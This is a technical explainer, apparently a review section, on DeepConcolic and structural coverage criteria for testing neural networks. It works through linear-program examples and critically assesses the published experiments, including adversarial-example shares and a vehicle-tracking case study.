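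The number of images also rose with each digit, from about 1,000 to 10,000. SS coverage depends on pairs of inputs, and 10,000 images form about a hundred times as many pairs as 1,000. Coverage could have risen for that reason alone, and the experiment did not include equally large sets of fewer digits for comparison. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) later kept the size fixed at 800 images and measured 0% SS coverage whether the set contained one digit or ten, though it applied the criterion to groups of neurons.

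SS coverage is low for ordinary images because two photographs of different things, or even two handwritten sevens, usually switch many neurons in a layer, and the criterion allows only one to switch. Suitable pairs mostly have to be near-copies of each other, so a tester who wants high SS coverage has to generate them. The criterion therefore steers testing towards tiny changes to known images, and such changes can also produce adversarial examples. Yet higher SS coverage need not mean more adversarial examples. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a correlation of −0.54 between SS coverage and the proportion of adversarial images in a small experiment with 200 test sets on one CIFAR-10 network.

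## How does DeepConcolic produce a test for an uncovered requirement?

DeepConcolic, the tool that Sun and colleagues built to raise coverage, works on one uncovered requirement at a time. It looks for an existing test that comes close to satisfying the requirement, then computes a small change that would make the test satisfy it. The method adapts *concolic testing*, a technique for finding bugs in ordinary programs.

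### Concolic testing of programs

Suppose a C program has a branch that runs only if a 32-bit integer x equals 10. A random value of x has one chance in 2³² of reaching it. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) describes a tool that calculates inputs that reach such branches. While the program runs on actual values, DART records each condition the program encounters as a formula in the program's inputs.

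One of the paper's examples is a function of two integers that crashes if x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10. DART begins with random values, in this case x = 269,167,349 and y = 889,801,541. The two numbers differ, but 2x is not equal to x + 10, so the function doesn't crash. The record of the run is

$$x\neq y,\qquad 2x\neq x+10$$

and every input that satisfies both formulas takes the same route through the function. DART now negates the last formula, which gives 2x = x + 10, and passes the new list to a constraint solver. The solver returns x = 10 and leaves y as it was. The second run crashes, and DART has found the bug.

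Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005) coined the word "concolic" in *CUTE*, from "cooperative concrete and symbolic execution". Concrete execution runs a program on actual values, and symbolic execution traces it using formulas in place of values. Their tool extended the method to programs whose inputs contain pointers. They credit Larson and Austin with combining the two first, although that earlier method looked for errors only along the path the concrete run had taken.

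Concrete and symbolic execution each make up for a weakness of the other. Random concrete tests rarely reach an unusual branch, and symbolic formulas can become too hard for the solver. Godefroid and colleagues give the example of a branch on whether x³ is positive, which a solver for linear formulas can't handle. DART uses the result from the concrete run and continues, so it can still solve for later conditions. It records each time it takes this shortcut. If the search ends with no shortcuts and no crashes, DART has run every possible path, and no input crashes the program.

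### Why networks seemed a good fit

Sun and colleagues expected concolic testing to suit neural networks particularly well. An image classifier may take tens of thousands of pixels as input, which makes random testing difficult. Symbolic execution can't cover all the activation patterns because there are far too many. A concolic tool needs to analyse only a few patterns, which it can choose using concrete runs.

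A network is also linear within one activation pattern, so a solver that stays within the pattern never has to handle nonlinear terms such as x³. Most programs lack this convenience.

Concolic testing is harder for networks than for programs in two ways. First, every input to a network passes through every neuron, whereas a program run takes only some of the program's branches, so the list of formulas is long even for a small network. Second, a new path in a program may expose an error by crashing, but a network returns a label whatever its activation pattern. DeepConcolic therefore needs a separate oracle to decide whether a new test has revealed an error.

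### A common language for requirements

DeepXplore and DeepGauge each came with criteria of their own. Sun and colleagues wanted one generator to serve all of them, so they defined a small language in which a tester can write the requirements of many criteria. It is a fragment of *quantified linear arithmetic over rationals*. A typical requirement has the form

$$\exists x.\,e\qquad\text{or}\qquad \exists x_1,x_2.\,e$$

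where e is a statement about one or two inputs. The basic statements compare a sum with zero, and the sum may contain neuron values, before or after ReLU, multiplied by constants. Testers can join statements with "and", negate them, or count them, as in "at least q of the following are true". Counting with q = 1 amounts to "or". The language also allows "for all" in place of "there exists".

A test suite satisfies ∃x. e if at least one of its tests makes e true, because x ranges only over the tests in the suite, not over all possible inputs. Checking whether a given suite satisfies a requirement takes time polynomial in the suite's size. But deciding whether any suite could satisfy it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

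Write u[x]_{k,i} for the weighted sum of neuron i in layer k on input x, and ap[x]_{k,i} for whether the neuron is on. Three of the criteria from the previous sections then look like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Neuron:}\quad & \exists x.\; ap[x]_{k,i}=\text{true}\\
\text{SS:}\quad & \exists x,y.\; \bigwedge_{l\neq i} ap[x]_{k,l}=ap[y]_{k,l}\\
& \qquad\quad \wedge\ ap[x]_{k,i}\neq ap[y]_{k,i}\ \wedge\ ap[x]_{k+1,j}\neq ap[y]_{k+1,j}\\
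\text{Boundary:}\quad & \exists x.\; u[x]_{k,i}-h_{k,i}>0\quad\text{and}\quad \exists x.\; u[x]_{k,i}-l_{k,i}<0
\end{aligned}$$

In the boundary requirements, h and l are the neuron's upper and lower bounds, and u is its value before ReLU. Since u can be negative, a test can make it fall below l even though the neuron's output can't go below zero.

#### Lipschitz coverage

The fourth criterion is about the network's behaviour as a function and not about its neurons. A network is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant c if its output never changes more than c times as much as its input:

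$$\|v[x_1]_K-v[x_2]_K\|\le c\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

Here v[x]_K is the vector of values in the output layer. (The paper has layer 1, the input layer, instead of K. This must be a misprint, because the formula would then compare the change in the input with itself and hold for any network with c = 1.) If two images differ by 0.01 and a score changes by 0.2, the ratio is 20, so the constant for that network must be at least 20.

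For a chosen c, the tester divides the input space into small, possibly overlapping regions. Each region X contributes one requirement:

$$\exists x_1,x_2.\;\big(\|v[x_1]_K-v[x_2]_K\|-c\,\|x_1-x_2\|>0\big)\ \wedge\ x_1,x_2\in X$$

A pair of tests satisfies this requirement if it proves that c is not a valid Lipschitz constant in that region. Some regions may contain no such pair, so full coverage is usually impossible. Unlike a covered neuron, which is neither good nor bad, a covered Lipschitz requirement identifies a place where the network reacts more steeply than the tester specified. Low coverage therefore suggests that the network is robust, provided that the search was thorough.

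### The loop

DeepConcolic starts with a network, a list of requirements and a suite that may contain just one input. It then repeats these steps:

1. Remove every requirement that the suite already satisfies.
2. Run the tests in the suite and choose the test t and the remaining requirement r that appear closest to each other.
3. Compute a new input t′ near t that satisfies r.
4. Add t′ to the suite if it lies within a set distance of an input whose correct label is known, and return to step 1.
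5. If t′ is too far away, go back to step 2. Once the attempts have used up a set amount of computation, record r as failed.

The loop ends when no requirements remain or when all the remaining ones have failed. DeepConcolic then passes the whole suite to the oracle.

DeepConcolic chooses its target before it makes the input, which differs from the more common way of using coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a typical loop in which a program repeatedly mutates seed inputs and uses the resulting coverage to choose the next seeds and mutations.

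Step 5 is a problem if the published pseudocode is taken literally. The choice in step 2 depends only on the suite and the remaining requirements, and a rejected input changes neither, so the algorithm would choose the same test and requirement again and get the same answer. An implementation has to remember which combinations have failed or introduce some randomness. The released version of the tool, documented by Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, gives each linear program a random lower bound on the distance between the new input and the old one, so repeated attempts can give different results.

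### Choosing where to start

Step 2 replaces each yes-or-no requirement with a number that tells how close a test comes to satisfying it. For neuron coverage, this number is

$$c_k\cdot u[t]_{k,i}$$

An inactive neuron has a negative sum, and the closer the sum is to zero, the smaller the change that should be needed to activate it. DeepConcolic therefore picks the test and neuron with the highest sum.

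The factor c_k corrects for differences in scale between layers. In Sun and colleagues' example, the lowest values in two successive layers are −10 and −100. A neuron at −1 in the first layer is a tenth of the way from zero to its layer's minimum, while a neuron at −2 in the second layer is only a fiftieth of the way, so the second neuron is arguably closer to switching on. Sun and colleagues estimate c_k from a large sample of inputs so that average values in all layers have about the same size.

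The factor can change the choice in the toy network from the previous sections. On the input (0.1, 0), four of the six hidden neurons are on, counting n₂₂, whose sum is exactly zero. The two uncovered neurons are n₂₃, with a sum of −0.1, and n₃₃, with a sum of −0.4. Without scaling, n₂₃ comes first. But over the six inputs in the earlier table, the average size of a value is about 0.68 in the first hidden layer and 3.4 in the second. Dividing by these averages gives −0.15 for n₂₃ and −0.12 for n₃₃, so n₃₃ comes first.

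For boundary coverage, DeepConcolic chooses the neuron closest to one of its bounds, again after scaling. For a Lipschitz requirement, it picks the two tests in the region for which the left side of the inequality is largest. For SS coverage, it takes a decision neuron and looks for the condition neuron whose sum is closest to zero, positive or negative, by maximising

$$-c_k\cdot|u[t]_{k,i}|$$

This rule ignores the decision neuron, so it can choose a condition neuron that can't flip the decision, as the toy network shows. Suppose the decision neuron is n₃₁ and the only test so far is (0.1, 0). The sums of the three condition neurons are 0.4, 0 and −0.1, so the rule chooses n₂₂. But if n₂₂ switches off while the other two keep their signs, n₃₁ equals twice the output of n₂₁, which can't be negative, so n₃₁ stays on. The next candidate, n₂₃, doesn't work either, because only the input (0,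 0) has all three condition neurons on, and n₃₁ is zero there, which still counts as on. Only n₂₁ can flip n₃₁ from this starting point, and the rule ranks it last.

Sun and colleagues present these rules as heuristics that worked well in their experiments and note that others are possible. An obvious improvement for SS coverage would be to account for the weight between the two neurons, as the MC/DC paper does in its shortened list of pairs.

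### Solving for the new input

In its main form, step 3 uses a *linear program*, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the new input x and all the neuron values it produces. Because of ReLU, their relationship is not linear over the whole input space, so DeepConcolic first fixes which neurons should be on or off. Each ReLU then becomes one of two linear rules.

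For neuron coverage, DeepConcolic copies the activation pattern of t for all layers before the target neuron and reverses the target neuron's own state. The other neurons in its layer and everything after them can't affect the target, so the program ignores them. To keep x close to t, the program minimises the L-infinity distance. Written out, the problem is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & d\\
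\text{subject to}\quad & -d\le x_i-t_i\le d && \text{for every input value } i\\
& u_{k,i}=b_{k,i}+\sum_h w_{k-1,h,i}\,v_{k-1,h} && \text{for every neuron involved}\\
& u_{k,i}\ge 0,\quad v_{k,i}=u_{k,i} && \text{for neurons that should be on}\\
& u_{k,i}<0,\quad v_{k,i}=0 && \text{for neurons that should be off}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line of constraints forces d to be at least as large as the largest change. The Euclidean distance would not work here because it involves squares.

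#### Switching on one neuron

The toy network is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose DeepConcolic starts from (0.1, 0) and wants to switch on n₃₃. In the first hidden layer, n₂₁ and n₂₂ must stay on and n₂₃ must stay off, so

$$4x_1+x_2\ge 0,\qquad -2x_2\ge 0,\qquad -x_1+x_2<0$$

With these three signs fixed, n₂₃ contributes nothing, and n₃₃ becomes

$$-(4x_1+x_2)+4(-2x_2)=-4x_1-9x_2$$

At (0.1, 0) this is −0.4, and it has to reach zero. Lowering either input raises it, so the best use of a distance d is to lower both by d:

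$$-4(0.1-d)-9(-d)=-0.4+13d\ge 0$$

The smallest solution is d = 0.4/13, or about 0.031, which gives a new input of about (0.069, −0.031). This input still satisfies the three sign constraints, so it is the answer.

The suite now has two tests, and only n₂₃ remains uncovered. It is in the first hidden layer, so there is no earlier pattern to preserve, and the only condition is −x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The nearest solution to (0.1, 0) is (0.05, 0.05). Adding this point as the third test brings neuron coverage to 100%.

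In both solutions the target neuron's sum is exactly zero, which is typical because an optimiser that minimises distance stops as soon as the constraint holds. The neuron counts as on under the definition in the papers, even though its output is zero, as it would be if the neuron were off. Berthier and colleagues instead define an activated neuron as one with a positive output, so a tester using their definition would have to constrain the sum to be slightly more than zero.

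#### Switching two neurons together

To cover the pair (n₂₁, n₃₁) under SS, again starting from (0.1, 0), DeepConcolic has to flip both neurons without changing the signs of n₂₂ and n₂₃. The constraints are

$$4x_1+x_2<0,\qquad -2x_2\ge 0,\qquad -x_1+x_2<0,\qquad 14x_2<0$$

The last one is n₃₁, since n₂₂ is now the only neuron feeding it. Lowering both inputs by d changes the first constraint to 0.4 − 5d < 0, so d must be greater than 0.08. There is no smallest solution because the inequality is strict, so a practical solver needs a small margin. For example, d = 0.081 gives the new input (0.019, −0.081), where n₂₁ is −0.005 and n₃₁ is about −1.13.

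This is much closer to the starting point than (0, −1), the partner in the MC/DC paper's example. As in that example, though, n₃₁ falls below zero because n₂₂ rises, here from 0 to 0.162. Minimising the distance reduces the interference from other neurons but doesn't remove it here.

#### Crossing a boundary

For boundary coverage, DeepConcolic keeps the activation pattern of t and adds one constraint, which requires the neuron to exceed its upper bound or fall below its lower bound, whichever is nearer. Suppose the highest value of n₃₂ on the training data had been 2. At (0.1, 0), n₃₂ is 1.2, and with the same activation pattern it equals 12x₁ − 9x₂. Raising x₁ by d and lowering x₂ by d gives 1.2 + 21d, which exceeds 2 when d is above 0.8/21, or about 0.038.

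### When the linear program has no solution

Sun and colleagues write in the MC/DC paper that the LP approach gives a strong guarantee and "is able to return an input pair as long as one exists". This guarantee holds only for the starting test and activation pattern fixed in the linear program.

For example, the input (0, −1) switches on only n₂₂ in the first hidden layer. Suppose DeepConcolic starts from this input and tries to switch on n₃₁. With that pattern, n₃₁ equals 14x₂, so x₂ must be at least zero, but keeping n₂₂ on requires x₂ to be at most zero. That leaves x₂ = 0, where n₂₁ stays off only if x₁ is negative and n₂₃ stays off only if x₁ is positive. The linear program therefore has no solution, and the solver correctly reports that no input with this pattern activates n₃₁. An input with a different pattern can activate it, such as (0.1, 0), where n₃₁ is 0.8.

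The same applies to pairs. Once the starting test is given, the SS requirement determines the signs in the condition layer. If that layer is the first hidden layer and the program has no solution, that starting test has no partner, though another starting test may still succeed. For example, the pair (n₂₂, n₃₁) had no solution from (0.1, 0), but (1, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.2) cover it, as the previous section mentioned. For pairs deeper in the network, the program also copies the signs of all earlier layers. The SS criterion doesn't require this, so the program may miss a suitable partner for the same starting test.

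A guarantee would require trying every possible activation pattern of the earlier layers, which concolic testing was meant to avoid. A single linear program per requirement is also unlikely to be enough, because linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, whereas Sun and colleagues say that deciding whether a requirement can be satisfied is NP-complete in general.

In DART, as in DeepConcolic, an impossible list of formulas rules out only one path. DART then tries the other paths, and its guarantee of completeness holds if it gets through them all. DeepConcolic stops after a set amount of work, so its list of failed requirements may include some that no input can satisfy and others that were only hard to reach from the tests it had. The coverage figure counts both kinds as uncovered. Adding tests to the suite should help with the second kind, because it gives the tool more starting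 points.

The size of the linear programs, which have more variables and constraints for deeper target layers, limits how often the tool can try to generate a test. Berthier and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a network with two convolutional layers that classifies small greyscale pictures of clothing. Even for this modest network, SS requirements typically lead to more than 100,000 constraints. In their sample run, ten attempts with a commercial solver produced three new tests.

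### Changing as few pixels as possible

A tester may prefer a test that changes a few pixels a lot to one that changes every pixel a little. The L0 distance suits this preference, but it isn't linear, so the linear program can't minimise it. For L0, DeepConcolic uses a search method from *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018).

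Ruan and colleagues designed it to find the smallest number of pixels that can change a network's label. It first considers all changes to a single pixel, then all changes to two pixels, and so on. For each set of t pixels, it looks for the values that reduce the network's confidence in its original label the most. If X is the set of images that differ from x₀ only in those pixels, and c_j is the confidence in the original label j, the largest reduction is

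$$S=\max_{x\in X}\big(c_j(x_0)-c_j(x)\big)$$

The method estimates this by trying a grid of values for each pixel. It runs all the resulting images through the network in one batch, which suits graphics processors. If the most damaging change to t pixels does not change the label, the network is safe against changes to that many pixels, up to the accuracy of the grid. To get an upper limit, the method combines damaging changes until the label changes.

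DeepConcolic uses the same search but changes its goal to match the coverage requirement. For neuron coverage, it looks for an image that activates the target neuron. For SS coverage, it looks for one that flips the signs of both neurons in the pair without flipping any others in the condition layer. For boundary coverage, it looks for one that takes the neuron's value past its bound. The search doesn't fix an activation pattern in advance, as a linear program does, so it can find solutions that a linear program would miss.

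The number of possible combinations makes the search slow. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with ten grid values per pixel, changing one pixel gives 7,840 images to try. Changing two gives about 31 million, from 306,936 pairs of pixels with 100 combinations of values each. The work grows exponentially with t, the number of pixels changed, and Ruan and colleagues prove that the underlying problem is NP-hard. Sun and colleagues found the search too slow for SS coverage, so they did not use the two together in their experiments.

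"Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks" counts this search as symbolic analysis because it handles a set of inputs in a single run, as a constraint solver does. This stretches the term, since the search runs the network on many actual images and never builds a formula. Only the LP version of DeepConcolic closely resembles concolic testing as implemented in DART and CUTE.

### Searching for a steep region

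Lipschitz requirements need two new inputs, and the ratio between the output change and the input change is awkward to maximise directly. Sun and colleagues therefore start from a known input t₀ and maximise the output change alone, considering only inputs within a distance Δ of t₀.

In the first stage, the program holds t₀ fixed and looks for the input t₁ whose output differs from that of t₀ the most. The distance between the two is at most Δ, so

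$$\frac{\|v[t_1]_K-v[t_0]_K\|}{\|t_1-t_0\|}\ \ge\ \frac{\|v[t_1]_K-v[t_0]_K\|}{\Delta}$$

and increasing the output change raises a lower bound on the ratio. After each step, the program checks whether the ratio itself exceeds c. If it does, the program has the pair it needs and stops.

If the search settles on a best t₁ without exceeding c, the second stage holds t₁ fixed and looks for an input t₂ in the same region whose output is as far as possible from that of t₁. The two inputs may now lie on opposite sides of t₀, up to 2Δ apart, so the lower bound on the ratio is half as large for the same output change. The program then holds t₂ fixed and searches again, alternating until it makes no more progress. It then stops trying to exceed c and returns the steepest pair it has found.

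Each search uses *compass search*, which needs no gradients. In its basic form, it tries a step up and a step down in each input value, moves whenever this improves the result, and shortens the step when nothing does. The paper cites a guarantee of "first-order global convergence". In optimisation, this normally means that the method approaches a point where small steps no longer help, wherever it starts, though that may not be the best point in the region.

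Maximising the output change can also steer the search away from where the output changes fastest. Suppose the output changes by 2 across a distance of 1, but within that distance it jumps by 0.1 over 0.001. The jump has a ratio of 100, yet the search selects the wider pair, which has a ratio of 2. The search can show that c is too small by finding a pair with a ratio above c, but it can't prove that c is valid by failing to find one.

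### From a new input to a verdict

A solution to the linear program may be useless as a test if it no longer resembles a real input. The validity check in step 4 guards against this by measuring the solution's distance from an input with a known label. The starting test may itself be generated, so without this fixed reference point, a series of small changes could lead far from any real image.

The 2021 version of the tool, described by Berthier and colleagues, instead checks how far the new input is from the one it was derived from. For images, the default limit is a quarter of the range. Over several steps, inputs could therefore move further than this limit from the original. For data whose values depend on each other, such as motion-sensor readings, a tester can switch on an additional filter that rejects inputs in unusually sparse areas compared with the training data.

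DeepConcolic chooses and computes tests without using the label-comparing oracle described earlier. DeepXplore's generator, by contrast, favors inputs on which networks disagree. A tester can therefore replace DeepConcolic's oracle without changing its generator, and any errors it finds are by-products of the search for coverage.

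## What did DeepConcolic find, and what did its experiments leave open?

In its first experiments, DeepConcolic reached high neuron coverage and found images that a network misclassified after a single pixel changed. Sun and colleagues ran it in 2018 on one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network, using a 24-core machine and a 12-hour time limit. Their coverage results are averages over at least ten runs.

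### Neuron coverage compared with DeepXplore

Both tools started from one randomly chosen image. DeepXplore has to compare several networks, so Sun and colleagues gave it their own network as the target and two that come with it. DeepXplore also limits how an image may change, and they tried three of its settings, which change the lighting, cover one patch, or black out several small patches.

| Tool and setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
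|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L-infinity | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, one patch | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, several patches | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic covered more than DeepXplore in every comparison, although on CIFAR-10 its L-infinity version led the best DeepXplore setting by less than two points. DeepXplore finished in seconds, but the paper doesn't report how long DeepConcolic took within its 12-hour limit. It also doesn't report what DeepXplore would have covered if it had continued with new starting images.

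Ordinary images can also activate most neurons. In the journal version of the MC/DC paper, images of zeros alone activated more than 90% of them, though probably in a different network, so a solver may be necessary only for the last few per cent. DeepConcolic's advantage here is that it can start from one image.

### Adversarial examples

For neuron coverage, DeepConcolic again started from a single image. For SS coverage and boundary coverage, Sun and colleagues started it from 1,000 images and tested only some of the neurons, to save time. A misclassified image counted as an adversarial example if no pixel had changed by more than 0.3 or, under the L0 distance, if at most 100 pixels had changed. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples for each criterion.

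| Criterion | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| SS coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

Some of the adversarial examples DeepConcolic found were as close to the original image as possible. Some differed by one pixel, and others by 1/255 in brightness, the smallest step the image format allows. For SS coverage on MNIST, though, the smallest change was 0.1215, or about 31 such steps.

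On MNIST, only 0.02% of the tests generated for SS coverage were adversarial examples, a share about 700 times smaller than for neuron coverage, even though SS coverage is the stronger criterion. That is one test in 5,000, so a typical run may not have found any. The ordering of the criteria concerns only complete coverage, so this result doesn't contradict it. A stronger criterion may also need many more tests, in which case it can find more adversarial examples even if they make up a smaller share. The table gives no counts, so we can't tell whether that happened here.

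The MC/DC paper had found much higher shares for the same criterion on MNIST, from 5.8% to 18.9%, also with linear programming and the L-infinity distance. Sun and colleagues don't explain the gap, but differences in the networks and the choice of neurons may account for some of it. The 1,000 starting images would also lower the share if the percentage includes them, which the paper doesn't specify.

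Changing the distance from L-infinity to L0 reduces the share for neuron coverage by a factor of 26 on MNIST but raises it by a factor of seven on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine coverage criteria under several distances. A single percentage is also a poor guide to a criterion's value, since the same criterion can look productive or nearly useless depending on the dataset and the distance.

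### The missing baseline

These percentages don't show whether aiming for coverage helped to find the errors. Suppose that 1,000 tests generated for neuron coverage include 139 adversarial examples, about the share found on MNIST. To judge what the coverage target contributed, we need to know how many adversarial examples a generator without that target would have found from the same starting images, with changes of the same size. The experiment is consistent with 20, which would mean the target helped a great deal, with 139, which would mean it made no difference, and with 400, which would mean it hindered the search.

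Larger changes to an image are more likely to alter its label. One criterion may force the generator to make larger changes than another does, and it would then produce more adversarial examples even if its requirements were worthless. The starting image also affects the number of adversarial examples. All the tests in a neuron coverage run are derived from one image, so if the network was already close to misclassifying that image, many of the tests will probably be adversarial.

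Random noise of the same size would be the simplest baseline, but it would be weak because it causes far fewer errors than carefully chosen changes. A gradient attack with the same time and distance limits would be a stronger baseline. To isolate the effect of coverage, a tester could use DeepConcolic's solver to flip neurons that earlier tests have already covered. These tests would differ from DeepConcolic's only in whether they raise coverage.

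### The Lipschitz experiment

Sun and colleagues did include a random baseline in their test of Lipschitz coverage, a search for regions where the output changes steeply. They tried to refute Lipschitz constants from 0.01 to 20 in the region around each of 50 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images. The baseline drew up to a million random pairs of inputs from the same region around each image.

For the first MNIST image, random search found pairs of inputs with a ratio of output change to input change of at most 3.23, and most were below 2. DeepConcolic found ratios of up to 10.38, mostly between 3.5 and 10. It also did much better than random search across the 50 images from each dataset.

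This is good evidence that the search works, but random pairs are a weak baseline in an image space. For example, a score could add half of an image's 784 pixels and subtract the other half. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the most effective direction changes this score by 7.84. If each pixel's direction is random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically changes by only about 0.28. Random search therefore misses steep directions even after a million attempts. The paper doesn't compare its search with one that follows the gradient, or report how many times its search ran the network.

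The comparison with the baseline also measures only coverage. Lipschitz coverage counts steep regions, so the experiment shows that DeepConcolic can raise this measure. Sun and colleagues reasonably argue that a network with a large Lipschitz constant is more vulnerable to adversarial changes, but they didn't check whether the steep pairs led to wrong labels.

### From a classifier to a vehicle tracker

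The group presented the tool at a software engineering conference in Montreal in May 2019. In *DeepConcolic*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019) claim that it detects errors "with sufficient rigour" for testing networks in safety-related applications. They also describe it as the first testing tool that lets users investigate particular parts of a network. The 2018 results support the second claim better than the first. Later in the same conference session, Zenan Li and colleagues from Nanjing University argued that structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading.

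A network in a safety-related application is usually one component of a larger system, and an error in the network may not cause an error in the system. In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) examined this with software that tracks vehicles in aerial video. The video covers about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames per second, and each vehicle is smaller than 10 × 10 pixels.

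The tracker first aligns recent frames and subtracts the background to find pixels that have changed. One network then decides whether a small window contains a moving object, and another locates vehicles when several may be close together. A *Kalman filter*, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts where the tracked vehicle will be in the next frame. It looks for the nearest detection and accepts it if

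$$D_t=\sqrt{(\hat z_t-Hs_{t|t-1})^{T}\,P_{t|t-1}^{-1}\,(\hat z_t-Hs_{t|t-1})}\ \le\ 2$$

Here ẑ is the detected position, Hs is the predicted position and P measures the prediction's uncertainty. In one dimension, D is the distance between the two positions divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 5 pixels, the filter accepts a detection 8 pixels away (D = 1.6) and rejects one 12 pixels away (D = 2.4).

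When the filter finds no acceptable detection, it continues with its own prediction and its uncertainty grows. With a standard deviation of 8 pixels, the detection 12 pixels away becomes acceptable. Accepting more distant detections can help the filter find its vehicle again, but can also cause it to pick up a different one.

Sun and colleagues used DeepConcolic's MC/DC testing to alter one to four consecutive frames so that the networks would miss the vehicle. They compared the resulting track with the original over at most 30 steps. In some examples the tracker went off course. In others it drifted but returned to the original track, because the rest of the system compensated for the networks' errors. The size of the deviation could also depend on which frames were altered. In one track, altering frames 5 and 6 caused a larger deviation than altering frames 11 and 12.

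Altering more frames did not always move the track farther from the original. In one case, changing frames 9 and 10 moved it farther than changing frames 9, 10 and 11. Sun and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty in the other components. A likely reason is that the outcome depends on which vehicles happen to be nearby when the filter resumes its search.

The study gives individual examples and doesn't report how often the tracker failed or recovered. It also doesn't report coverage or compare DeepConcolic with another way of altering the frames, so DeepConcolic serves here as one more source of adversarial images. But even a single track that recovers shows that a network's adversarial share is not the failure rate of the system around it. The case with frames 9 to 11 also suggests that testers can't find the worst outcome for the system just by looking for the most network errors.

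### Covering features instead of neurons

A persistent objection to structural coverage is that nobody knows what an individual neuron stands for. In response, *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) extends DeepConcolic to cover *hidden features*, patterns that involve many neurons in a layer. It connects these features in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with tables that give the probability of each variable's values.

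They build it in four steps:

1. They run the training data through the neural network and record the values of all neurons in the chosen layers.
2. For each layer, a statistical method reduces these values to a few features. One option is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of neuron values that vary most across the data. Another is independent component analysis.
3. They divide the range of each feature into intervals. The tester can add two outer intervals for values below and above anything in the training data.
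4. Each feature becomes a node with links to all the features in the next layer. The tests under examination then determine the probabilities in the tables.

*Feature coverage* is the average share of a feature's intervals that the tests reach with at least a small probability ε:

$$\text{BFCov}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{f\in V}\frac{|\{\text{intervals of } f \text{ with probability}\ge\varepsilon\}|}{|\{\text{intervals of } f\}|}$$

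V is the set of features. This criterion is closer to DeepGauge's multisection and boundary criteria, with features in place of neurons, though Berthier and colleagues call it the counterpart of neuron coverage.

*Feature-dependence coverage* is meant as the counterpart of MC/DC. It measures how many combinations of intervals in one layer occur together with each interval of a feature in the next. The paper's example has three layers with two features each, and every feature has two intervals. Each layer therefore has four combinations of intervals, so each feature in the next layer has a table of 2 × 4 = 8 entries. The tests reach every interval, so feature coverage is 100%. But two of the four features in the later layers have one entry of zero, so they score 7/8 each, and the other two score 1. Dependence coverage is the average of the four scores, 15/16 or about 94%.

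The tables grow quickly with the number of features. Ten features with five intervals each have 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations. The method is therefore practical only with few features and intervals.

Full dependence coverage is also an odd goal. A trained network is deterministic, so if the features captured everything that mattered in a layer, each combination would always lead to the same interval of a given feature in the next layer. With two intervals per feature, half of the table entries would then be zero, and a suite that reached both intervals of every feature could not exceed 50%. Coverage close to 100% would suggest that the features leave out much of what the next layer depends on. This argument is not in the paper.

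DeepConcolic generates a test by solving a linear program that targets a rarely reached interval, which is possible because each feature is a weighted sum. But the new input often misses the target when the tool runs it through the actual network. Berthier and colleagues attribute this to the detail lost in reducing a layer to a few features. Another likely cause is that their linear program requires only that a ReLU neuron's output be at least zero and at least as large as its weighted sum, so the solver can give a neuron an output that the real network would never produce. The tool still keeps inputs that miss the target if they come closer to it than the starting test did.

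The experiments tested the method on two small MNIST networks, mainly one with a convolutional layer, a layer of 42 neurons and an output layer. For each of the two criteria, feature coverage and dependence coverage, the paper plots 360 runs of up to 100 attempts, starting from 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified images. When the target was feature coverage, between 10% and 60% of the attempts produced a new test, but the number of new tests was not correlated with the coverage achieved. Coverage rose in steps, with long stretches between them when new tests did not increase it. When the target was dependence coverage, many runs stopped early, some because dependence coverage had reached 100% while feature coverage was still incomplete.

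Berthier and colleagues found most of their adversarial examples in the first 30 to 40 attempts, and mostly when they had added the outer intervals. They take this as a sign that values outside the training range are a good place to look for unusual cases. That is plausible, but they don't report the share of adversarial examples or compare it with the share from unguided changes. They also call DeepConcolic's approach "provably more efficient" than random generation at achieving coverage, but their experiments include no random generator. They didn't check whether the extracted features correspond to anything a person would recognise, although getting such features was the reason for moving away from neurons.

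### The public code

The code is on GitHub under an open-source licence. According to the tutorial by Berthier and colleagues, by March 2021 the repository held four tools from research funded by Dstl: DeepConcolic, testRNN, EKiML and GUAP. EKiML deals with poisoning attacks on random forests (classifiers made of many decision trees), and GUAP looks for a single alteration that fools an image classifier on a whole set of images.

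In the DeepConcolic tutorial's sample runs, the L0 search made 100 attempts on a network that classifies pictures of clothing. This took less than a minute and raised neuron coverage from 36.5% to 56.9%, producing 92 tests, four of them adversarial. Ten attempts with the linear program raised neuron coverage of the first layer from 37.5% to 37.8% and found no adversarial examples.

SS coverage rose far more slowly. Ten attempts took less than 15 minutes with a commercial solver and raised it from zero to 0.0034%, or four of 116,000 requirements. At that pace, covering all of them would take about 290,000 attempts. The run began with 100 ordinary images, but the tool doesn't count pairs formed among these images because checking them all would take too much computation. Its SS figure can therefore be lower than the suite's true coverage.

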